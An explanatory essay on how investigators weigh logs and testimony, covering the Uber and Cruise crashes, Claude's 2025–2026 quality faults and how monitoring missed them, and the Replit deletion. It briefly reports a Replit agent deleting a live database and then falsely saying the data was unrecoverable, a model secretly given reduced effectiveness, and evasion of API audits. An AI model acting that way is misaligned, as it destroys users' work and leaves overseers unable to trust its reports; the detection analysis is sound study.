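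Uber also ran a form of counterfactual replay, feeding the sensor data from the crash into a version of the software from September 2018. According to the company, this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Among other changes, the new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and no longer had the one-second hold. The replay suggests that the revised software would have prevented the crash, but it does not show which change would have been enough.

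### What Vasquez said and where she was looking

Vasquez told the NTSB that her personal phone had been in her purse and her company phone on the passenger seat. She said that just before the crash she had been using the tablet on the dashboard, where operators noted unusual events. According to Claims Journal (2018), an insurance trade publication, she also told federal investigators that she had not been using her mobile devices when the car hit Herzberg.

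The tablet's log contradicts part of this account. It recorded no input from Vasquez during the last 19 minutes of the trip, and the tablet displayed nothing that required any. She could have looked at the tablet's route map without touching the screen, but the cabin video shows her looking lower, towards the bottom of the centre console.

The video also shows her taking a phone out of a backpack before the trip and putting it at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. Unless she moved it afterwards, at least one of her two phones was not where she said it was.

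The NTSB found that the operator looked down towards the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads before the crash, or almost 11 minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue during an earlier lap. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Police counted more than 200 glances at the same spot in 22 minutes, according to *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018), by the Arizona public radio station KJZZ. The two counts imply similar rates, but if both came from the cabin video, the police count only confirms that the NTSB counted accurately.

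Together, the video and the vehicle's log show that Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before impact, just before the software first detected Herzberg. She looked up again about 1 second before impact, during the hold on braking. The alert sounded 0.8 seconds later, so it cannot have made her look up.

Police could not tell from the video what was on the phone, so they obtained records from the streaming service Hulu. Vasquez's account had played the television talent contest *The Voice* continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. Hulu had no part in the crash and created the record automatically, so it is strong evidence that the show was playing, but much weaker evidence that she was watching.

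Her lawyers later said that she had been listening to the show on her personal phone and looking at work messages on her company phone. This fits the Hulu record, and the cabin video doesn't rule it out. Courthouse News reports that the video shows Vasquez smirking and laughing before the crash, but she could have been laughing at something she heard. The NTSB's analysis refers to her personal phone in the console, but its description of the video mentions only "a cell phone". Records of when each phone's screen was on and when she opened any messages would be better evidence of which version is true.

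The later explanation is also open to doubt. It conflicts with her first account, in which the company phone was on the passenger seat and she was using the tablet, and it came after the Hulu record was public, when anyone defending her had to account for the show. The police view that she was watching seems more likely, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

Whether Vasquez was watching television or reading work messages has little bearing on the sequence of events, because in both versions she looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds. It matters more for explaining why she looked away. If she was watching television, she was breaking a rule for entertainment, but if she was reading work messages, she may have been responding to demands from her employer. Neither the video nor the streaming record can measure attention directly, and she could have been thinking about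 something else even while she was looking at the road.

### Findings from outside the vehicle's log

The car came with a Volvo system that could warn the driver of a collision and brake automatically for pedestrians. Uber had set this system to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The Volvo module that would have recorded the system's operation held no such data for the trip, so investigators could not learn from it why the system was off. Volvo and Uber told them that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other. The car's brakes also had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands from the two systems.

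Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and the pedestrian function was rated only up to 43 mph, about the speed the car was travelling. A closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British organisation, gave the results some support. The same model of car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

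A separate NTSB group examined Uber's hiring, training and safety culture. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to make notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that this allowed it to run more cars and that a new tablet had made note-taking easier. Training records show that Vasquez moved to the single-operator role on 25 October 2017. The NTSB concluded that a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her duties. This is plausible, but investigators could not test it.

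The NTSB also attributed Vasquez's distraction to automation complacency, meaning that people monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails. It based this on research in fields such as aviation and industrial monitoring. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, so she had plenty of opportunity to become complacent. But research on how people tend to behave cannot show why one operator started a television show before she left the garage.

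Company records show that Vasquez was not the only operator who used a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Managers seldom checked the cabin videos unless someone had reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at recordings of Vasquez before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. If managers had reviewed the footage regularly, they could have noticed the problem months earlier.

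### Who or what caused the crash

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software as the "probable cause". It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's lack of oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. To judge whether Vasquez could have prevented the crash, investigators returned to the street at night and tested how far away a driver could see a pedestrian. They estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to avoid her. KJZZ reports that police also concluded the crash would not have happened if Vasquez had been watching the road.

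Visual Expert, a website that criticises both investigations, says police ignored evidence that people supervising self-driving cars perform worse than people driving ordinary ones. It also accuses the NTSB of contradicting its own analysis by describing this problem and then blaming Vasquez. The first objection is good, because an estimate based on an attentive driver may overstate how well someone would do after supervising the same route dozens of times. The second goes too far, because even when a company gives someone a task that people tend to do badly, that person can still do it much worse than necessary.

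The counterfactual test does not single out Vasquez either. The crash probably would not have happened if she had been watching the road, but the same is true if Volvo's braking system had been on or if the software had kept track of Herzberg's movement. The records support each of these claims to varying degrees, but give no reason to call one the probable cause and the others contributing factors.

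In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea there was no trial, and no jury decided whether she had been watching the show or listening to it.

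### What her memory contributed

Vasquez was wrong about interacting with the tablet just before the crash, and probably about where at least one of her phones was. The records can show that a statement was false, but not whether she believed it. She may have filled a gap in her memory with her usual routine, since using the tablet was a normal part of her job. But she also had a reason to lie, because Uber could dismiss operators for using a phone while driving.

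Other parts of her account were useful. She described when she had slept, worked and travelled in the days before the crash, and investigators combined this with phone and employment records to rule out fatigue. She and other operators also said that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks during tests. This helped the NTSB show that Uber should have expected someone to cross as Herzberg did, although the agency's analysis changed "routinely" to "occasionally". John Dean remembered general patterns of this kind well, and several operators reported this one independently of what Vasquez said about the crash.

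## The Cruise collision in San Francisco, 2023: what the company knew and what it reported

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. General Motors (GM) owned about 79% of Cruise. Like the Uber car in Tempe, the taxi recorded the collision in detail, but this one had nobody inside. The testimony in this case comes from Cruise employees and concerns what they knew the next morning and what they told officials.

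Most of the evidence comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), along with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). Quinn Emanuel collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. But Cruise and GM were its clients, and it did not interview any of the officials who said Cruise had misled them.

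### How the car came to drag her

The woman was crossing 5th Street against the signal when a Nissan in the lane next to the Cruise car hit her at about 21.7 mph. The Nissan carried her for 1.7 seconds and then threw her into the Cruise car's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. The Cruise car braked only in the last quarter of a second and hit her at 18.6 mph. It stopped 1.78 seconds later, for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman beneath it, reaching 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

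Cruise later wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable", but its figures suggest that better software could have avoided it. The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and a brake command at least 0.78 seconds before the second impact would have prevented it. Software that responded to the first collision would therefore have had about two seconds to issue that command. A human driver probably could not have done the same, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

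The dragging had a different cause. After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over, depending partly on which part of the car had been hit. It inferred this from the object's last tracked position. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used for tracking detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, although she was in front of the car. It treated side impacts as less severe, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

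The software also kept losing the label "pedestrian". Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the impact, because at that stage the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a person. The changing labels in Tempe had affected that car's behavior, but in San Francisco the problem was the pedestrian's position.

The car was already in the outermost lane and had no need to pull over further, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map led the software to reject the spot. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of the dragging and the map error a contributing factor. The car would probably have stayed where it was if either error had been absent, so the counterfactual test gives no clear reason to rank them this way.

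The car finally stopped because its software mistook a difference in wheel speed for a fault, not because it detected that it was dragging someone. The left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others. Luu, who published detailed notes on Quinn Emanuel's report, writes that the wheel was spinning on the woman's leg and that the software flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor, which triggered an immediate stop. Without that fault, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet.

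Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from both reports and notes that Cruise's safety engineering practices were outside the scope of each. The reports therefore explain how the system failed much better than why its faults arose. For example, they do not establish why Cruise's process for checking maps missed the mislabelled edge.

### What the log was evidence of

The log correctly recorded that the software classified the collision as a side impact, but that classification was wrong. Investigators could use the entry to explain why the car pulled over, because the software acted on the classification, but not to establish where the woman was. Similarly, the recorded fault explains why the car stopped, although Exponent found no sensor failure that could have contributed to the incident.

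An investigator who had only these entries would probably conclude that the car had a minor side collision, pulled over routinely and stopped because of a faulty sensor. Even a complete and unaltered log could lead to this account, which omits that the car dragged a woman along the street. A log of a system's internal state is evidence of that state, but an investigator needs other evidence to check whether the state matched what happened.

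The car had also saved data that the error in its tracking software could not have affected. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the car's final stop. The wheel-speed readings also showed signs of what was happening, although the software drew the wrong conclusion from them. An investigation needs this raw sensor data as well as the system's interpretation of it. If Cruise had kept only the interpretation to save storage space, its engineers could have found out what the software concluded but not that it was wrong.

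Exponent used the video to time the events but not to judge how well a driver could have seen the woman, because a camera responds to light differently from a human eye.

### Who at Cruise knew, and when

The table combines Quinn Emanuel's findings with the timeline in Luu's notes. All times are on 3 October unless the table gives another date.

| Time | Record or event | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
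| About 10:17 p.m., 2 October | A contractor takes more than 100 photos and videos at the scene | The contractor had some understanding of the dragging, having seen blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car stopped |
| 2:14 a.m. | A 45-second video that shows the dragging becomes available | Nobody received a notification until 6:28 a.m. |
| 3:45 a.m. | Matt Wood, director of systems integrity, writes in the incident channel that the car drove on for one or two car lengths | Wood knew; when a colleague asked whether the woman was underneath, he replied that he believed so |
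| 6:00 a.m. | Crisis meeting of more than 100 people | Messages and interviews confirm that they discussed the dragging |
| 6:25 a.m. | Gil West, chief operating officer, messages six senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt | West told them the car had moved; the message does not mention the woman |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leadership meeting | Participants recall discussing the dragging |
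| 9:05 a.m. | Meeting to prepare for the federal regulator, NHTSA | Notes attribute to Alicia Fenrick, deputy general counsel, the view that the movement was the "biggest issue" |

By 9:05 a.m., several of the people who would brief officials knew that the car had dragged the woman. Who else knew is harder to establish. The incident channel had 77 employees in it when Wood posted his message, but that doesn't show how many of them read it. The database that held the contractor's photos recorded that more than 100 employees had opened it, but not which photos they had viewed.

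An attendance list has the same weakness. Prashanthi Raman, the vice president of global government affairs, is listed as attending the 6:00 a.m. meeting, but she told investigators that she did not know about the dragging when she briefed the mayor's office later that morning. She may have missed that part of the meeting or misremembered when she found out. Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, said he did not know about the dragging when he went into a briefing at 11:30 a.m. and learned about it around noon. Messages that people wrote themselves, such as Wood's, are much stronger evidence of what they knew.

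Even a detailed incident record can contain errors. Quinn Emanuel's report puts the meeting with the mayor's office at 9:05 a.m. in one passage and 10:05 a.m. in another. The later time seems right, because Wood took part in both that meeting and the 9:05 preparation for NHTSA.

### What officials saw, and what employees remembered showing them

Cruise planned for Wood to play the 45-second video at its briefings and for his colleagues to wait for questions. They would mention the dragging only if an official asked.

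At 10:30 a.m. Wood played the video to NHTSA from his home computer. Attendees told Quinn Emanuel that it kept freezing or going blank, and at least two recalled that Wood once paused it after the impact to answer questions and never restarted it. Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer who attended, wrote in a message soon afterwards that the video had "cut out before the vehicle started moving again". In late October he drafted an answer for staff claiming that the team had shown NHTSA the full video. The draft separately mentions the copy that Cruise sent NHTSA on the afternoon of the meeting, so this claim was about the meeting itself. He may have forgotten the interruption or been more concerned with defending the company, so his message from the day of the meeting is better evidence of what NHTSA saw.

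An official also asked whether the car's sensors could detect that the woman was trapped, and Wood said yes, according to the meeting notes. Exponent later found that the software had briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Wood's answer was true of the sensors but misleading about what the software recognised.

Attendees also remembered someone saying that the last thing you would want to do is move the car with a pedestrian underneath. At least two said that Wood said it first and the official repeated it, while a third said the official said it first. Like John Dean in his Watergate testimony, they remembered the subject better than the exact exchange. Quinn Emanuel thinks the remark was probably about the rescue, but it could have given NHTSA the impression that the car had never moved with her underneath.

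The sharpest dispute is over which video Cruise showed at the 11:30 a.m. briefing for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued its driverless permit. All but one of the Cruise attendees who remembered which video Wood played said it was the full one. DMV officials said the footage ended when the car first stopped. The agenda linked to a 12-second clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, but Quinn Emanuel found no sign that Wood had shown it. At noon, Wood apologised to Raman for "the bandwidth issues", which supports the claim that the connection was poor, although the meeting notes don't mention it.

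Cruise's security staff examined Wood's computer and found that he had the full video at the time and had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they could not tell which video he had played. Wood said that his media player's history listed only the full video. This gives his account some support but does not establish what appeared on the officials' screens.

A DMV official's remark on 13 October does not establish that the DMV had already seen the full video. When Cruise showed the DMV a different, six-camera video that day, the official reportedly objected that it was not the one they had seen before and asked for the "9 camera view". The full video had nine camera views, but according to Luu's notes the 12-second clip did too, so the official could have meant either.

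Quinn Emanuel concludes that Wood probably played the full video and that the internet connection may have hidden the dragging. If so, both sides could be giving honest accounts, with the Cruise employees remembering the file Wood played and the officials remembering what they saw.

A fourth briefing, at 3:30 p.m., supports this explanation. Wood played the full video without technical problems to officials from the city's transport agency, police and fire department, who noticed that the car had moved with the woman underneath and asked about it. Two Cruise employees watching the video for the first time also noticed the car start moving again. DMV officials would therefore probably have noticed if they had seen the whole video clearly, although some Cruise attendees thought the DMV officials had been too shocked to keep watching.

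### What the written reports left out

Under an NHTSA order, Cruise had to report the crash within a day and send updates after 10 and 30 days. The instructions called for a description of "the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who said he did not know about the dragging drafted the first report. Company policy required Fenrick and the communications director to approve it, and Rubenstein also saw the draft. Someone changed "launching" to "deflecting" in the statement about the Nissan knocking the pedestrian in front of the Cruise car, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise submitted the report at 2:37 p.m., more than five hours after Fenrick had identified the car's movement as the biggest issue.

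Before filing the 10-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident and, in particular, on the woman's condition. One replied, "Unfortunately no." He later said he had meant only her condition, but the paralegal took the reply as an answer to both questions, so the report stated that there were no updates. *Forbes* had published a local politician's claim about the dragging several days earlier.

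Cruise's written answer to the CPUC on 19 October was misleading, although nothing in it was false. Cruise wrote that the car had hit the pedestrian and then tried to reach a "minimal risk condition" by pulling out of the lane, but did not mention that she was under the car at the time. Nothing in the wording would have prompted a reader to ask about this. Cruise did attach the full video, so an official who watched it could have discovered the omission.

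Cruise also gave reporters a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car had stopped, but for less than a tenth of a second. The communications team did not know about the dragging when it drafted this line shortly after midnight. It kept using the line into the afternoon, after senior leaders had discussed the dragging and decided not to change the company's public statement.

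In its 30-day report, filed in early November, Cruise finally acknowledged that the car had pulled the woman forward. Rubenstein had thought the report didn't need to include this because an upcoming recall notice would mention it, but GM pressed for its inclusion and Bleich ordered it.

### How well the explanations hold up

The poor video connection explains why NHTSA did not see the dragging on the morning of 3 October, and messages sent that day support this account. But it does not explain why the written reports omitted the dragging. Cruise employees also knew that the video had failed, so they had even more reason to describe what NHTSA had not seen.

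Quinn Emanuel puts much of the blame on the company's fixation on correcting press reports that had left out the Nissan. The messages are consistent with this. When West reported that the car had moved after the collision, Vogt suggested simulating how a Cruise car would have behaved in the Nissan's position. Fixation could explain why people overlooked the dragging, but the leaders who met at 6:45 a.m. considered it and chose not to tell the press. Some employees explained its omission from the NHTSA report by saying that the report only had to cover the collision itself, but this is hard to accept given the explicit request for post-crash details.

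Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It argued that Cruise was unlikely to have tried to hide the dragging from the DMV while sending NHTSA the full video on the same day. Cruise uploaded that video at 1:40 p.m., about an hour before it filed the first report. This is a good argument against a plan to conceal the dragging permanently, but a weaker one against a decision to say nothing and hope that nobody asked. Some employees reported hearing that a colleague had felt lucky when the DMV did not notice. One of them had written in a text message that he "heard him tell people" this, but later clarified that he had not heard it directly. The accounts could all go back to one conversation, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent accounts would be.

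Cruise later admitted more than Quinn Emanuel had found. According to a November 2024 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to "impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and follow a safety compliance programme. Prosecutors would defer the charge for three years and could revive it if Cruise broke the agreement.

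The admission is stronger evidence on whether the company was at fault than Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, because Cruise made it against its own interest and after a criminal investigation. But Cruise also had a reason to settle. The press release does not name anyone who intended to mislead NHTSA, so it cannot show whether Fenrick, Rubenstein or anyone else deliberately left out the dragging.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because of the car's behaviour and partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 for its incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). The CPUC, in California, was also pursuing Cruise, which faced a possible fine of $1.5 million and had offered to pay $75,000, according to Fortune (2024).

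## Claude's degraded answers in 2025: a fault that users noticed before the monitoring did

Cruise's engineers knew when and where their car had hit someone, but some AI failures have no such event to start from. In August and early September 2025, Anthropic's language model Claude gave some users worse answers than usual. Claude also makes mistakes when nothing is broken, so most individual bad answers proved little. The clearest sign of a fault was that bad answers became more frequent.

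The main account is Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults in the software and servers that ran the models.

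### The three faults

Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are Claude models of different sizes. The dates below are for Anthropic's own service.

| Fault | Models and dates | Share affected | How Anthropic confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; Anthropic began installing a fix on 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | It counted the misrouted requests, but did not publish how it found them |
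| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published | It identified a faulty setting and reversed it |
| Errors in selecting the most probable next words | Haiku 3.5, from 25 or 26 August to 4 September; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | It reproduced the error in a short test program |

The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The worst hour came two days later. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one user could get a whole conversation of poor answers while another noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude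 Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The second fault affected servers that used Google's TPU chips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability, then picking one. A faulty setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never appear. An answer in English might contain a stray Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

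The third fault had the opposite effect, because it could remove the most likely token. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 97% (an invented figure). If the software drops "Paris" from the list of candidates, the model has to pick a much less likely token.

Engineers had seen a version of this in December 2024. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on how many requests the chips were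 processing together. The bad answers required both the old bug and the removal of the workaround, so each counts as a cause under the counterfactual test.

This bug was hard to catch because it could appear or disappear when engineers turned on their debugging tools. They isolated it in a short program that gave wrong results on TPUs and correct results on ordinary processors. Running the program on both was a counterfactual replay in which only the hardware changed, so it is strong evidence about the mechanism.

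The evidence on which models the fault affected is weaker. Anthropic confirmed it on Haiku 3.5. The company reversed the change on Opus 3 after noticing user reports that fitted the fault, and on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the problem there. Its earlier status notices, in *Model output quality* (2025), listed Sonnet 4 as affected, apparently by this fault, and said the company had "identified" an effect on Opus 3. An investigator with only the status page would overestimate how much Anthropic had established.

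### Why the monitoring missed them

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), safety tests, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. It admitted its tests had not captured what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent might write a broken line, then fix it after seeing the error message. The agent would pass a test that checks only the finished program, even though the user had seen the mistake. Anthropic also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live servers, which suggests it had not been doing so.

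Averages can also hide a fault that is severe for a few users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each send Claude 20 requests, and that it normally fails on two of each person's 20. A fault then hits ten people, and because routing is sticky, Claude now fails on 12 of each person's 20 requests. Total failures rise from 2,000 to 2,100 out of 20,000, or from 10% to 10.5%. A benchmark of 500 questions could not detect this. At a true failure rate of 10%, chance alone would make the number of failures vary between about 37 and 63, and the fault would add only two or three.

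The ten people can see that something is wrong, but some people whose service is working normally will also see unusually many failures. If each request has an independent 10% chance of failing, about 1% of users will have six or more failures in 20 requests, which is at least three times the usual rate. That would include about 11 of the 990 unaffected people, so Anthropic could receive about as many complaints caused by chance as by the fault.

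To detect a decline in quality, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend comparing two versions of a system question by question instead of comparing their average scores. Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and the new version gets 880. If these were two unrelated samples, the difference could plausibly be chance. But suppose the versions differ on only 30 questions, of which the new version fails 25 that the old one passed and passes five that the old one failed. If neither version were better, each would be equally likely to pass any of those 30 questions, and the new version would fail 25 or more of them only about once in 6,000 times. The researchers found that this method could detect a drop in accuracy of just 0.3%.

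The misrouting in early August would still have been hard to detect with this method. At a rate of 0.8%, about eight of 1,000 test questions would have reached the wrong servers, and none would have if Anthropic had run the tests on a separate system. Even a working model gives different answers on repeated runs, so some answers would have changed from right to wrong anyway.

The faults also overlapped. Each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so Anthropic saw what looked like random degradation with no single cause. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI, while the corrupted output affected neither platform. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them to that day's load-balancing change because they had no good way to link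 their records of the two.

Reading the bad conversations would have helped, but Anthropic's privacy rules limited when engineers could do this, particularly if the user had not submitted the conversation as feedback. These rules protect people who discuss their health or their employer's code with Claude. A user who reported a bad answer through the app gave engineers evidence they might not otherwise have been able to see.

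### What the complaints could establish

Users were right that something was wrong, and Anthropic said detailed reports from them helped it identify and isolate the faults. But a wave of complaints doesn't prove that there is a fault. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, found the August fault notable because such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users also accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and OpenAI denied having significantly changed its models after release.

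If people complain almost as much when nothing is broken, complaints alone should barely change an investigator's estimate of the odds of a fault. A sudden rise in complaints is better evidence, although news coverage or a price change could also cause one. Specific reports are better still. A vague complaint like "Claude got dumber" could appear in almost any week, but a working system is very unlikely to put a Thai word in the middle of an English answer. A handful of reports of that kind could justify an investigation even if the average benchmark score had not moved.

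The number of complaints is also a poor measure of quality. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new models, paraphrases posts about Claude. They include complaints that the model ignored instructions, and about message limits and the cost of subscriptions. In another post, a user says Claude Code "blows me away every single day".

Two Claude users could give contradictory reports and both be accurate about what they saw, because they might have been using different servers, models or platforms. Anthropic's engineers needed to know what the people with bad answers had in common, so reports of good service were useful too, if they gave the model, platform and time.

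Users' memories are fallible. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a developer's blog post, lists worse edits, lost context and contradictions. Its writer insisted that "we weren't imagining it", but the post appeared after the company had confirmed the faults. Like the people who misremembered their predictions about Nixon's trips, the writer may have remembered being more certain than they had been. A complaint dated mid-August would be better evidence.

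Users were less reliable about the cause. Some suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude to save computing power. Willison (2025) noted that the company addressed this accusation directly, saying that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, and outsiders can do little to check. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a provider could covertly substitute a cheaper model, and explains why a customer who sees only the answers would find this hard to detect. Statistical tests exist, but a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send those to the genuine model, a risk that *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tries to reduce.

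Still, the bugs explain the 2025 symptoms better than throttling does. A company trying to save money would have no reason to insert Thai words into English answers. Anthropic also shared its test program for the third fault with the team responsible for the TPU compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. People outside the company could therefore check that part of its account, but the public has only Anthropic's word for the misrouting.

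### The same gap in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in early 2026. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes in the program around the model, and said that people using the models directly through the company's API were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, and reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it introduced a feature that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude kept working but increasingly lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep messages between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words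 unless a task needed more, and removed it four days later.

Testing again missed problems that users saw. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March, but neither its own use of Claude Code nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. The deletion bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder to reproduce, one of which hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It again credited users who had submitted feedback or posted reproducible examples.

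The effort setting was a different kind of failure. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results, which the company accepted in exchange for faster answers. Its monitoring had detected a drop, but the company misjudged how much users would mind.

Some users had better evidence this time, because Claude Code saves transcripts on their own computers. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 saved sessions. Claude read 6.6 files per edit in early February but only 2.0 by mid-March. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) attributes what seems to be the same analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD.

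The analysis has serious weaknesses. Claude wrote it, most of the January logs were missing, and the user had moved from a few simultaneous sessions to ten or more during the same period. Harder or less closely supervised work could also have changed how often the agent read files. But the logs recorded what the agent had done. In an online discussion of the analysis, a user who claimed to be its author warned that people without saved logs had "only memories to go off of".

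Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied in that discussion (as bcherny) that Anthropic had started hiding Claude's reasoning from the saved transcripts, so an analyst could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. The warning is fair, but the hiding cannot explain the whole decline, because the analysis estimated that reasoning was already about 67% shorter by late February, before the hiding began in those logs. Cherny also mentioned a change on 9 February that let the model decide how long to reason, which fits the timing better. Anthropic's postmortem does not include that change among its three causes.

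bcherny then examined five transcripts from another user. Telemetry showed that this user's requests had all used high effort, which ruled out the new default as the cause. In the transcripts, Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with long reasoning were correct. He suggested turning off the feature that let the model choose how long to reason. The user did so and reported similarly poor results, so the feature was at best part of the explanation. Even so, the transcripts and telemetry had narrowed the possible causes more than general complaints could.

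Users who suspected that Claude was reasoning less were right about the default setting, but the reason for the change is harder to establish. Anthropic said that high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen and used up customers' allowances too quickly. Nolan reported outages and tighter usage limits, which suggest that the company was also short of computing power. The log analysis tested whether Claude reasoned less at busy times and found that, after 8 March, it reasoned about 18% less in off-peak hours than during the working day. Its author still concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning by load, citing low points at 5 p.m. and 7 p.m. Pacific time. Those low points are weak evidence, because some of the analysis's 20 hourly figures would be low by chance. Users also cited falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different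 sets of tests, according to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*.

Anthropic's April postmortem repeated that the company never intentionally degrades its models. In June 2026 it disclosed an exception in the technical documentation for a new model, Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) reported that the model would deliberately give less effective help with developing advanced language models, without telling users. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and said it would notify users whenever this restriction applied. It had expected the hidden version to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so the effect would have been even harder to find in an average than the misrouting of early August 2025.

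## What an AI system says about its own failure: the Replit deletion and the experiments

When an AI agent destroys something, people often just ask it why. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses, asked a coding agent why it had deleted his company's live database. The agent belonged to Replit, a service that lets people build software by describing what they want. The agent admitted the deletion, explained it, and wrongly told Lemkin that he could not get the data back.

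### What the Replit agent got right and wrong

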